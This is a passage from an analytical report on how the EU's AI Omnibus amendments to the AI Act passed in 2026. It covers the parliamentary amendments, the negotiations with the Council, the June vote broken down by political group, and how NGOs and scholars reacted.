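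The groups to the right of the EPP, namely the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe, and the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations, had about twice that support. ECR and the Patriots forced 18 roll-call votes on their amendments. They lost all 18, but received between 189 and 220 votes in 16 of them.

One of the Patriots' amendments, which won 206 votes, would have let small companies and small mid-caps comply in a simplified way with parts of the requirements on risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping. If the company that sells the CV-sorting software were small enough, this could have affected its core duty to look for bias. The Patriots added a condition that a company's AI had to be trained on computers in the EU, which would have denied the relief to a European start-up that built its product on an American model. Only 112 members supported that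 part.

Parties on the right wanted fewer rules, but they also tried to limit or monitor the Commission's power. The Patriots tried to delete the changes that gave the AI Office more power, and lost by 443 votes to 195. In committee, ECR had proposed that the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. According to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, its Polish negotiator, Piotr Müller, called this "a basic transparency safeguard" and regretted its rejection. López Aguilar, a Socialist, had made a similar request in January, but he wanted to know who had influenced the bill, while Müller wanted to monitor how the Commission would use its new powers.

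The vote on registration was the closest of the roll calls on the committees' own amendments. The committees wanted to delete the Commission's change and so keep the duty to register systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. Members agreed by 444 votes to 176, a comfortable majority for the bill's critics on this point.

### The failed talks of April and the deal of 7 May

Negotiations with the Council began quickly. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reports that the institutions had planned a first political meeting for the day of the March vote. The second meeting, on 28 April, ended without a deal after twelve hours. Agence Europe later dated it to 28 March, but the Greens' statement on the failure is from 29 April, which supports the April date.

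In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA accused the EPP and Virkkunen of finding a far-right majority in the Parliament to stall the talks, on orders from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The group also said Virkkunen had proposed a two-week break instead of acting as "an honest broker". Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in the civil liberties committee, said the EPP had put exemptions for companies ahead of "effectively protecting women and children".

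The dispute was over the Parliament's plan to take all products out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. Van Sparrentak had called this "complexification" in March, because it would replace one standard for high-risk AI with twelve. Agence Europe reported that seven governments, including those of Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, opposed the plan. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country favoured "simplification, but not deregulation", as it had in June 2025.

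The Greens were probably right that Germany's interests mattered. On 30 April Markus Richter, a state secretary in the German digital ministry, recommended moving only industrial products. A week later the negotiators agreed on much the same thing when they exempted machinery. But Richter asked for less than the Parliament's mandate, so his proposal is not evidence that the German government ordered the breakdown. Kokalari was also defending a position that the full Parliament had adopted by a large majority, though the Greens disliked this part of it.

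On 5 May Virkkunen said she was "very confident" of an agreement. The positions on the AI Office and the new ban were already fairly close, and the August deadline was less than three months away. The negotiators reached the deal on 7 May, according to both the European Commission and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### Who abstained in June, and why

National ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament debated the bill on 15 June and voted the next day.

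The table gives the final vote by group, from the European Parliament's roll call.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
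| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions in June. In March only 68 members had voted against the Parliament's position or abstained, so many of those who abstained in June must have supported that position.

According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Müller had said in the debate that ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules or support AI development. The Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations made the same complaint. ECR's position was consistent with its earlier description of the March compromise as "only a partial" step forward, and the deal with the Council then dropped much of what industry had gained in the Parliament's mandate, including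 the exemption for medical devices.

ECR also tabled amendments in June. According to Pisonero Hernández's pre-vote article, *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, one would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market. The Act already exempts this work, except for testing in real-world conditions. Another amendment would have tied high-risk status to a genuine safety function. The Parliament did not vote on the amendments because a majority supported the compromise text.

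The Patriots went further and moved to reject the deal. Their motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Yet only 6 Patriots voted against the law itself, while 51 abstained and 20 voted for it. Perhaps most Patriots thought the law too weak but preferred it to having the high-risk rules start in August. Abstaining let them object without risking the delay.

Members divided by nationality as well as ideology. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, accounting for almost a third of all abstentions. Szczepanski reported that the French delegations in Renew and the Socialist group largely abstained, and that the French Socialists voted against the deal. The roll call hardly supports the claim that the French Socialists voted against it, as only four Socialists of any nationality did so. Renew members complained in the debate that the law did not go far enough, which may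 explain some of the group's French abstentions but is unlikely to explain those of the French Socialists.

Most of The Left voted no, and its members cast more than half of all the votes against the law. Most Greens voted for it, although both groups had said in the debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and that there had been no need to reopen the AI Act. Both welcomed the ban on nudifier apps.

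Of the 231 members who voted no or abstained, 141 belonged to the three groups that wanted more deregulation, so not all of the 231 were opponents of it. The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour, enough to pass the law without those three groups.

The law passed with the support of the centre, including many members who had said it should not exist. This only partly fits Naranjo's claim that the outcome was due to political majorities very different from those that adopted the AI Act and the GDPR. The new majorities probably influenced the negotiations, where the EPP could threaten to vote with the groups on its right.

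The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). Ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted it, since whichever ministers meet next can adopt a text once governments have settled it. Digital Policy Alert gives 27 July as the date of entry into force.

### How each side judged the result

The Commission stood by Virkkunen's assurance on 7 May that the law would not lower "the bar on safety". In its statement that day, it promised businesses easier implementation while "maintaining its benefits for European society, safety and fundamental rights". However, the high-risk rules had not yet brought any benefits that could be maintained, and will now bring them later.

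EDRi urged both institutions to reject the deal, which it called "a deregulation file presented as simplification". Its most general objection took up a question McNamara had asked in January. It argued that if lawmakers can reopen a law before it applies, companies that lost the first negotiation can use the transition period to try again. The objection seems well founded, because the final law went beyond the delay that the missing standards could justify. Machinery makers, for instance, obtained an exemption that was in neither the original Act nor the Commission's proposal. McNamara described that exemption as limited and subject to "clear safeguards".

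ECNL also called the law "harmful deregulation", but was more positive about the negotiations. Under the heading "Worst changes averted", it credited civil society with stopping the Commission from ending the registration requirement for systems that providers themselves exempt from the high-risk rules. It was angrier about the process. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum to give the Commission outside expertise, but the forum did not yet exist when the Commission prepared the bill. The Commission did hold "reality check" meetings, but ECNL says it invited mainly companies.

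BEUC also had a mixed reaction. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*, it welcomed the decision to keep medical devices and toys under the Act but regretted the exemption for machinery. It also worried about the Commission's new power to limit some of the Act's duties for products later. Lawmakers attached conditions to that power, but consumers will not know how much it matters until the Commission uses it.

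The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who had warned that standards might still be missing on the new dates, criticised the changes as cosmetic. The requirements for high-risk systems are nearly unchanged, but the permanent exemption for systems sold before December 2027 is more than a cosmetic change.

In *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, PISM, a Polish research institute on international affairs, concluded that the law was part of a trend of deregulation that benefits American Big Tech rather than European competitiveness. It also said that it is too early to assess how the law works. That caution applies to its own prediction about Big Tech, since the high-risk rules do not start for another year.
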